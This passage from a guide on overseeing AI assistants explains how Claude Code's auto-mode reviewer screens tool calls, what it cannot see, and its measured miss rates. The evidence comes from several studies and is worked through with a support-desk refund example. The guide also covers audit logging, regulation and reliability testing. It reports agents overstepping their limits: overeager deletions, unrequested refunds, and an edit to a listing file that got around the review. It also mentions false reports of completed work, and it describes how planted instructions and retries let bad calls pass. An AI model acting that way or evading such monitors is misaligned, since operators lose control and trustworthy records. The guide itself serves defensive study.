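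The reviewer gets everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. The first was a fast filter that answered only yes or no and was told to block when in doubt. If the filter flagged a call, the model examined the same material again and reasoned step by step before deciding. Most calls passed the filter, so the slower stage ran only occasionally.

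The reviewer follows more than twenty written rules, for example against irreversible deletion and against sending internal data outside. Anthropic's later documentation divides the rules into levels. At a support desk, they might look like this:

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the call whatever the user asked for | Sending refund records to an outside address |
| Soft deny | Blocks the call unless an exception or an explicit request covers it | Paying a refund |
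| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft rule | Refunding a delivery fee |
| Explicit request | Overrides a soft rule if the user described the exact action | "Refund $85.50 on order 8841" |

"Sort out the double charge" would not count as an explicit request, because it doesn't mention a payment.

A model interprets all four levels, so even a hard rule is weaker than a policy check in code. An individual developer can also add an exception that overrides the organization's soft rule. Anthropic therefore tells organizations to put absolute bans in Claude Code's ordinary permission settings, which apply before a call reaches the reviewer. Likewise, the support desk's $100 limit belongs in code, and the reviewer should check only the calls that pass it.

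### What the reviewer doesn't see

Claude Code shows the reviewer the user's messages and the assistant's calls, but removes the assistant's own text and the functions' results. In the case of the overeager refund, the reviewer would see only part of the session:

| Part of the session | Shown to the reviewer? |
|---|---|
| The manager's question about October's total | Yes |
| The calls to `find_customer` and `list_refunds` | Yes |
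| The list of refunds, with the note "Charged twice" | No |
| The assistant's explanation of why Northwind needs a refund | No |
| The proposed call to `issue_refund` for $85.50 on order 8841 | Yes |

This is enough to block the payment, because the manager only asked a question.

Removing the assistant's text prevents the assistant from persuading the reviewer that a bad call is safe. Removing the results keeps planted instructions away from the reviewer. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the assistant to post the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer can catch this call without reading the file, because the user never asked the assistant to post passwords anywhere.

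Anthropic found that the reviewer performed worse on a test of overeager actions when it also saw the assistant's text and the results. The reviewer had the fewest misses when it saw only the calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

However, the reviewer can't check where a call's argument came from. If a call names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the assistant found that job or invented it. At the support desk, `C-1043` would look as plausible as `C-1042`, and the reviewer would have no record that Northwind had already received its $85.50.

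Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that its software collects. For example, before a command that could discard a developer's recent work, the software now gives the reviewer a list of changes the developer hasn't saved to the project's history. A support desk's host application could similarly supply the customer's full name and the order's earlier refunds, but leave out free text such as the customer's note.

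Text in the user's own messages still reaches the reviewer. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI assistants, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for it was in the user's message. That fits its design, because auto mode looks for consent in those messages. But if the manager pastes a customer's ticket into the chat, the reviewer may treat the customer's words as the manager's own. It would be safer to let her select the ticket on the screen, so that its text arrives as a function's result.

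A similar problem arises when one assistant delegates work to another, because the first assistant's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Claude Code therefore reviews the delegation while the user's request is still visible. It also reviews the second assistant's actions before passing back the results.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude Code sends the assistant the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops the process because nobody is there to approve calls.

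These limits matter because each retry gives a bad call another chance to pass. If the reviewer missed 17% of bad calls and each attempt were independent, an assistant that tried up to three times would have a 43% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.83³). The real figure may be lower, because a reviewer that blocks one attempt will probably block a similar one. It could be higher if the assistant uses the reason given for a block to rephrase the call. A support desk could be stricter with payments and send every further refund to the manager after the first block.

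### From coding to other apps

Anthropic described the design publicly on 25 March 2026. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

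The safety data Anthropic published with these changes cover only Claude Code, and mainly actions that change something or send data out. They don't show how often the reviewer would stop an assistant from reading Northwind's emails when the manager had asked only about refunds. The reviewer also never checks the final answer.

Some users return to manual review for sensitive work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who reviews calls manually when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, but a support desk might reasonably make the same exceptions for `issue_refund` and `send_message`.

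### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of calls. For ordinary calls it reported the false-positive rate, the share of good calls that the reviewer blocked, and for the other two sets the false-negative rate:

| Calls | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Good calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
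| 52 real overeager actions | Bad calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Bad calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some bad calls that the filter had caught.

The 17% is nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which assumes a random sample. But Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the set can't include bad actions nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases.

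The 0.4% is statistically more precise, but it comes from people at an AI company using a coding tool. Support staff might phrase their requests less precisely, which would give the reviewer less evidence of what they wanted.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 calls

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are bad. Anthropic's rates for the two stages together would give roughly these results:

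| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad calls | 17 | 3 |
| 9,980 good calls | 40 | 9,940 |

The reviewer blocks only 0.4% of good calls, but good calls are so much more common than bad ones that they would make up about 70% of the blocked calls. The fast filter alone would block about 848 good calls and 19 bad ones. If only two of the 10,000 calls were bad, nearly all the blocks would be false alarms, and a person asked to check them could easily get used to overruling the reviewer.

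The example combines a 0.4% rate from ordinary traffic with a 17% rate from a small set of chosen cases. The 20 bad calls are an assumption. Between two and six of them would pass across the confidence interval for the 17% rate.

Gusto's staff found at least one block in about 10% of session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But by the same arithmetic, if every session had 26 calls, false alarms on 0.4% of calls would produce that result even with no dangerous actions. Someone would have to check how many of the blocks were correct to know what they achieved.

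### Later evidence from Anthropic

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

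Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure makes the new version look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen ones, the new version would miss about 8%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not a miss rate for real use. Anthropic also published no matching figure for good calls, so the new version may raise more false alarms.

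Anthropic's evidence from real use is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and the software may flag the two modes differently. For example, manual and auto mode could be equally safe, each with serious harm in ten of 1,000 sessions. If the software flagged all ten in each mode, but flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%. Blocked attempts could inflate the number of flagged auto mode sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

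Manual sessions may also contain riskier work. The Gusto engineer, for example, switches to manual review when he works on live systems, as Anthropic recommends. The comparison included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Its results are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they can't show how much harm it prevents.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

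Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, report a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old versions of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one, the user says "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains jobs with similar names that the assistant must leave alone. An answer key lists the items the user authorized the assistant to change.

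They ran the requests in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. The assistant attempted 253 changes, more than half of which went beyond what the answer key allowed:

| Changes | Bad ones allowed | Good ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits it never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

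The unseen edits explain part of the 81%. When the assistant couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the file that listed the objects. This file was inside the project, so auto mode's fixed rules allowed the edit without a review. A support desk would have the same gap if it reviewed `issue_refund` but exempted a general `update_record` function that could mark a refund as approved.

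Without those edits, the reviewer still missed 70.3%, so most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% must have other causes. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, and somebody noticed they were wrong, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The reviewer isn't given the results that would show who owns each job, so a call that cancels a single wrong job looks routine.

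The two tests also define consent differently. The answer key counts "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel the job. Anthropic tells its reviewer to read authorization conservatively and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. A reviewer that follows Anthropic's rules could block some calls that the benchmark counts as good. This difference may have raised the 31.9%, but it doesn't explain the missed bad calls.

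Ji and colleagues say their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. They used simulated systems and one version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. Claude Opus judged each action, and a person agreed with 44 of 50 judgments. Auto mode made little difference overall in this test. The assistant completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without it.

A support desk can expect both kinds of request. "Refund $85.50 on order 8841" leaves little to interpret, but "Refund the damaged orders from October" requires the assistant to choose among similar orders, as in AmPermBench. For requests like the second, the platform shouldn't assume that a reviewer would miss only 17% of the wrong choices.

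### When identical calls have different effects

The same call, with the same arguments, can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old files and rebuilds a program. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project, so the command might remove only files that the computer can recreate in one project but delete the source code in another. Similarly, a refund of $85.50 on order 8841 is correct if Northwind is still waiting for the money and a duplicate if Northwind has already received it.

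They tested whether reviewers could tell such cases apart. They wrote 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran a harmless program. They also built Caper, a system that runs the command in an isolated environment after saving a copy of the environment's original state. A model then reviews a short report of what the command did. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

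| What judged the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, with only the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When Caper's reviewer saw only text, it prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the safe twins. Showing it predicted effects reduced the harm further, but it still blocked too many safe twins. It could distinguish harmful calls from their safe twins only when it saw the observed effects.

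The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer for both auto mode and Caper, so the comparison is informative, but the auto mode figure doesn't describe Anthropic's product as sold. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark with more varied kinds of harm. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

Caper can restore files but can't take back a payment, so a support desk couldn't try out a refund this way. The host application can calculate the effect instead and show the reviewer that total refunds on order 8841 would rise from $85.50 to $171.00. If the customer was overcharged by only $85.50, a rule in code could reject the second refund without a reviewer.

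### Did the user agree to this action?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the assistant tried to overwrite the project's shared history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

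People find this judgment difficult too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office work were authorized. They reached no clear majority on 28, and on the other 78 the majority agreed with the benchmark's answer key 72 times. Some of a reviewing model's measured errors may therefore be cases on which careful people would disagree. A better model won't always resolve these cases, because the user may never have considered the action.

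For refunds, the platform can use code instead of the reviewer to make this judgment, by comparing the call with the manager's stored approval. The reviewer can then help decide which other calls to show the manager. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had started building such a system before auto mode appeared. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

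### Would a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers each missed 17% of bad calls and their errors were independent, both would miss only 2.9%, or 29 of every 1,000 bad calls. But if the second reviewer missed exactly the same calls as the first, 170 would pass, and paying for the second review would not reduce the number missed.

Some evidence suggests that blind spots overlap. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, people refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models. Wu and colleagues also tested five text-based reviewing systems from several developers, and harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of SABER's tasks, depending on the system. They don't report whether the systems failed on the same tasks, but all five systems lacked information about what the commands would do.

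The assistant and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. A model that takes "clean up" as permission to delete something when it acts may interpret the phrase the same way when it reviews. In AmPermBench, the assistant ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had named as the reviewer a month earlier. None of these tests measured how much a different reviewer model would help.

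However, changing the model doesn't supply missing information. A different reviewer that sees only the manager's question and the calls still couldn't tell that `C-1043` is Northwind Logistics.

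## What must be recorded so that a call can be reviewed later?

The record must show who asked, what the assistant was allowed to do, what it called, what the call returned and what the assistant told the user. Suppose that in January 2026 the finance department reports October refunds to Northwind of $1,825.50, but on 4 November the assistant told the manager that the total was $1,625.50. The assistant may have missed a payment, or the database may have changed since. If the platform kept only the question and the answer, nobody can tell which happened. Running the query again doesn't help, because it searches the database as it stands in January.

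The stored result shows that the assistant correctly reported what the database held when the manager asked. It lists three refunds, and the platform's log shows that a colleague entered a fourth, for $200 and dated 30 October, on 6 November.

### The questions a reviewer asks

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The signed-in user, the time and the exact request |
| Under whose authority did the call run? | The assistant's identity, the user it acted for, and the scopes and row filters in force |
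| Which versions were running? | The model, the prompt, the tool schemas and the policy rules |
| What did the assistant call? | Every function and its arguments, including refused calls |
| What came back? | The status and the result, as the model received it |
| Who or what approved it? | The decision of the policy check, the model reviewer or the person |
| What changed? | The values before and after, and any payment number |
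| What did the user see? | The final answer, including figures that code inserted |

The record of each call should name both the assistant and the person it acted for. If the assistant signs in with a manager's credentials, its actions look the same as hers in every audit log, as the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned in comments to the US government. An investigator then can't tell whether the manager or the assistant paid a refund.

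The record should include versions because developers keep changing the system. If a developer rewrote the description of `list_refunds` in December, a test in January would use a different schema from the one the model had in November. Some model names also point to whichever version is newest, so the host application should store the exact version that answered. Even with the same versions, a model can respond differently to the same input, so a successful repeat doesn't prove that the original call was correct.

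For approvals, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response. The host application should also store the prompt exactly as the manager saw it. If a standing permission covered the call, the record should identify that permission.

### One complete entry

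This is what the host application might store for the Northwind question, with the identifiers and hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "trace_id": "7c1e04b9",
  "asked_at": "2025-11-04T09:12:07Z",
  "asked_by": "staff-17",
  "request": "How much did we refund to Northwind in October?",
  "authority": {
    "assistant": "support-assistant",
    "on_behalf_of": "staff-17",
    "scopes": ["customers.read", "refunds.read"],
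    "regions": ["Americas", "Europe"] },
  "versions": {
    "model": "example-model-2025-10-01", "prompt": "p-31",
    "tool_schemas": "s-12", "policy": "r-8" },
  "functions_offered": ["find_customer", "list_refunds"],
  "calls": [
    { "call_id": "call_1", "function": "find_customer",
      "arguments": { "name": "Northwind" },
      "started_at": "2025-11-04T09:12:08Z",
      "policy_check": "allowed", "approval": "not_required",
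      "status": "complete",
      "result": [ { "customer_id": "C-1042", "name": "Northwind Traders" } ] },
    { "call_id": "call_2", "function": "list_refunds",
      "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042",
                     "from": "2025-10-01", "to": "2025-10-31" },
      "started_at": "2025-11-04T09:12:10Z",
      "policy_check": "allowed", "approval": "not_required",
      "status": "complete", "returned": 3, "total": 3,
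      "result": {
        "currency": "USD",
        "refunds": [
          { "date": "2025-10-03", "amount": 1200.00, "customer_note": "Damaged pallet" },
          { "date": "2025-10-17", "amount": 340.00,  "customer_note": "Late delivery" },
          { "date": "2025-10-29", "amount": 85.50,   "customer_note": "Charged twice" } ] } } ],
  "changes": [],
  "answer": "We refunded Northwind $1,625.50 in October, in three payments.",
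  "answered_at": "2025-11-04T09:12:13Z",
  "previous_hash": "e41b77c0",
  "hash": "03da95f2"
}
```

The `changes` field is empty because both functions only read data. For a refund, it would hold the payment number and the order's refunded total before and after the call. The entry lists the scopes but leaves out the access token, because anyone who can read the log could use the token.

### Why the host application has to write it

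The assistant's account of its actions is unreliable evidence, as the false reports of completed refunds described earlier show. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's responses looks like an audit trail but is useless to an investigator because it lacks the underlying calls and permission decisions. Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security company, argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that an organization should treat an assistant's account of an incident as a claim to check. The record should still include that account, labelled as the model's words, because a false explanation may itself be the fault under review.

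The host application can record every call it runs without relying on the model. It should log each call before running it and add the result afterwards. If the software crashes while paying a refund, the log will then contain a call with no result, which a reviewer can check against the payment records. If the host application can't write to the log, it should not pay refunds until the log works again.

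Parnes also recommends keeping records where the assistant can't reach them. At the support desk, the assistant's credential should have no permission to edit or delete log entries, and none of its functions should change them indirectly.

### One identifier in two logs

The host application knows what it sent to the database, but only the database knows which rows it read or changed. To connect the two, the host application creates a `trace_id` when the question arrives and sends it with every call, along with the `call_id`. The platform's log might then contain these lines:

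```text
09:12:08  support-assistant for staff-17  read customers  1 row   7c1e04b9/call_1
09:12:10  support-assistant for staff-17  read refunds    3 rows  7c1e04b9/call_2
```

If the second line showed four rows, the reviewer would know that a refund had disappeared between the database and the model, perhaps because the software cut a long result short. A line recorded under the assistant's identity with no matching trace would mean that a call had bypassed the host application. As with idempotency keys, the model shouldn't write either identifier.

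The identifier must be passed through every service involved. The Model Context Protocol no longer links one request to the next, so a platform that uses outside servers must send the identifier with every request and ask the servers' operators to log it.

### Detecting later changes

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to alter or delete old ones. Because an administrator may be able to switch that protection off, a platform can also use a *hash chain*. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and changing one digit of the text almost certainly produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

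```text
hash(n) = H( contents(n) + hash(n − 1) )
```

If somebody changes the $340 refund in entry 48213 to $540, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they also recalculate that hash, it won't match the original hash, which is also recorded in entry 48214.

Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To expose this, the platform can copy the latest hash every hour to a separate system that the log's administrators can't change. A rewritten chain would no longer match the copy. Entries written since the last copy could still be changed without detection.

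The reviewer has to compare the trace with the platform's log, because the chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the host application wrote it or whether the application left out a call.

### What existing logs leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It describes each operation as a *span*, a timed entry that carries a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common field names for requests to a model, and related conventions cover assistants and their calls. According to the database company Greptime (2026), versions released in 2025 and 2026 added details of tool calls and then fields for the Model Context Protocol.

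TrueFoundry, another vendor, reports that the conventions were still marked "Development" in August 2026, so the names may change. One version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for the new name would miss older entries. A platform should therefore store the version of the conventions with each entry.

According to TrueFoundry, the conventions cover areas including model operations, assistant steps, tool calls and evaluation results. Its list doesn't include approvals or the values of a business record before and after a change, so a support desk would have to define those fields itself. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional fields that a developer has to switch on. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is enough for measuring speed but could omit the trace of a disputed answer.

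Microsoft 365 has a built-in audit log for Copilot, its assistant for documents and email. An entry shows who used Copilot, when, in which application and with which files. It identifies the prompt and response but doesn't contain their text, which Microsoft stores separately. From the audit log alone, a reviewer could learn that Copilot had used a refund spreadsheet, but not what total Copilot gave the user.

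A log can also omit things by mistake. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault that let Copilot use a file without the file's name appearing in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, reportedly without notifying customers (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*).

Changes to the assistant's settings need to be recorded too. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants, failed to log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including certain changes to sharing and authentication. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but that two of the four affected kinds of event were later logged inconsistently, a problem that remained in March 2026. A platform can find such gaps by performing each kind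 of action on a test account, checking that a log entry appears, and repeating the test after updates.

### Personal data in the record

A full trace copies personal data from a database protected by row-level filtering into a log that may have no such protection. The trainee who can't look up American customers could read Northwind's refunds in the manager's trace. The log therefore needs its own access limits, and the platform should record who opens it. A developer investigating slow calls needs to see times and function names but not customers' notes. When a person must review a case in detail, AWS recommends showing the context in the signed-in interface where they approve calls, or through a link that soon expires.

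Data that the assistant never reads doesn't need redacting. If the host application drops `customer_note` before the result reaches the model, the note also stays out of the trace. For values that the model does need, the platform can replace each customer's name in the log with the same code each time, so that a reviewer can still check that two calls concerned the same customer. But redaction can also remove evidence, because without the original notes nobody can tell whether one of them contained a planted instruction.

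A platform can store the record in two parts. The first holds identifiers, function names, versions, statuses and approvals, and the platform might keep it for two years. The second holds the request, arguments, results and answer, with stricter access controls and a shorter retention period. The first part contains a hash of the second, and the hash chain covers only the first, so the platform can delete the second part without breaking the chain.

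Someone could easily reverse a plain hash of a small refund by hashing every likely amount until one matched. To prevent this, the host application should add a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and delete that value when it deletes the contents.

How long to keep the contents depends on how late problems are discovered. Parnes cites incidents that took 72 and 84 days to detect, so a platform that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had nothing to examine. The Northwind dispute also arose about two months after the answer. EU data protection law, however, allows an organization to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. A platform can delete records of routine lookups on schedule and keep a disputed trace until the case is resolved.

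### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems. They fall on *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on *deployers*, who use it in their work. A company that sells a support platform with a built-in assistant would usually be the provider, and the business running the support desk would be the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
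|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

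Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. It prescribes specific fields only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, but it is consistent with the evidence on approvals. A log entry marked "approved" doesn't show whether the manager had the facts she needed to judge the payment.

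These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July. Providers and deployers now have until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I (Data Protection Report, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change.

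Many question-answering assistants are not high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, staff evaluation, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not totalling a customer's refunds. The classification depends on the intended use, so the same kind of assistant could become high-risk if the provider also offered it for ranking support staff by performance. In either case, data protection law applies whenever the traces contain personal data.

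### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary guidance for assistants that act through other software, which it calls agents. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to promote standards, open protocols and security research for them, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a proposed NIST project, including how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action to a person's authorization. A host application can record the action itself, but a statement of intent is only a claim generated by the model.

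The project excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. But its description of an agent includes software that gathers further information in response to an instruction and returns an answer, so the support-desk assistant appears to qualify even when it only reads data.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October after more than 600 responses, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for a separate identity for every agent, a link to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet satisfy every principle. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. In a November conference session, *Advancing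 Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned.

On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, though deployers can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, even though an attacker gave the instruction. If the assistant pays Northwind a refund that nobody requested, the reviewer can classify the incident only by reading the model's input, including the customer's note.

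## How can an auditor measure whether the system is reliable?

An auditor can ask the assistant questions with known answers, deliberately make its functions fail, and check a random sample of real sessions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the period and conditions in which it was measured.

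An audit of the support desk's assistant could follow these steps:

| Step | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Defines an error and sets the highest acceptable rate |
| 2. Review permissions | Compares what the assistant can do with what its tasks need |
| 3. Ask prepared questions | Compares calls and answers with a key, several times per question |
| 4. Inject faults | Makes functions fail in a test copy and reads what the assistant reports |
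| 5. Sample live traces | Checks randomly chosen sessions against the platform's records |
| 6. Report error rates | Gives each rate with its uncertainty |
| 7. Repeat | Tests again after any change of model, prompt or schema |

### A claim that could turn out false

An auditor needs a claim that a test can refute, such as "Of the refund totals the assistant gave staff in November 2025, fewer than 1% had the wrong customer, dates or amount." "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to refute. Payments and reading data that nobody asked for each need a separate claim with a stricter limit.

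The auditor should define how reliability will be measured before seeing any results. The auditor has to count unanswered questions separately, because an assistant that answers every question with "could not be determined" never gives a wrong total.

### The permissions actually granted

The auditor takes the list of functions, scopes and row filters from the running system, because the design documents may be out of date. If an assistant that only answers questions has a credential that can run `issue_refund`, that is a finding even if the assistant has never issued a refund.

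Next, the auditor tests the limits in a test copy of the platform. Signed in as the trainee, the auditor asks about Northwind, and the lookup should fail. The auditor also sends an `issue_refund` call with the assistant's credential, without involving the model. Asking the assistant for a refund is a weaker test, because the model might decline even if the credential would allow the payment.

### Prepared questions with known answers

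The test copy contains invented customers whose records don't change, so the right answers stay the same from one audit to the next. The questions should cover the known ways of going wrong:

| Situation | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Two customers are called Northwind | Ask which one the manager means |
| A customer received no refunds in October | Report zero |
| The refunds fill more than one page | Add up all the pages |
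| The trainee asks about an American customer | Say that the trainee has no access |
| A customer's note contains a planted instruction | Answer the question and ignore the instruction |

The answer key should also list the calls that each question needs. Otherwise, an assistant that gives the right total would pass even if it read Northwind's emails without needing to.

Many companies have no labeled test set. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 75% worked without a benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials comparing two versions on real users. Some teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label their test data. Teams commonly began with a few questions that experts had answered, then added cases from real use.

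Answer keys contain errors too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks. At the support desk, two people should work out each answer separately. They should recheck questions the assistant passed as well as those it failed, since a faulty key can mark a wrong answer as right.

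### Scoring the model before other software corrects it

If the model invents a customer number, the host application may reject it and let the model try again. An auditor who looks only at the final answer will miss this mistake.

In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) use an earlier experiment to illustrate the difference between a model's reliability and that of the whole system. GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. A program then checked each plan and sent invalid ones back for revision. With these checks and revisions, the whole system produced valid plans for 88 of the problems.

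The support desk needs both figures, with and without the checks' corrections. Managers see the corrected results, but the uncorrected figure shows how much the system depends on the checks. If a new model makes twice as many bad calls and the checks catch most of them, the final answers may barely change. The extra errors would show up when a developer adds a function that the checks don't cover.

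The auditor should score every call as the model wrote it, before the host application blocks or changes anything. In the test copy, the policy rules can run in observe mode, which Cartagena and Teixeira used to record forbidden calls without stopping them.

### Repeated runs

Because a model's answers vary, one correct answer is weak evidence. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k runs all succeed with probability pᵏ:

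| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that eight in a row succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

This calculation assumes that the assistant is equally likely to fail every question. Suppose instead that it always answers 90 of 100 prepared questions correctly and always fails the other ten. Its average is still 90%, but it answers 90% of the questions correctly eight times in a row. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by repeating each question, and they need different remedies. If the assistant always fails a particular question, there is probably a specific cause, such as a misleading function description. Occasional failures on every question are harder to trace to one fault, so the platform may need to check every answer.

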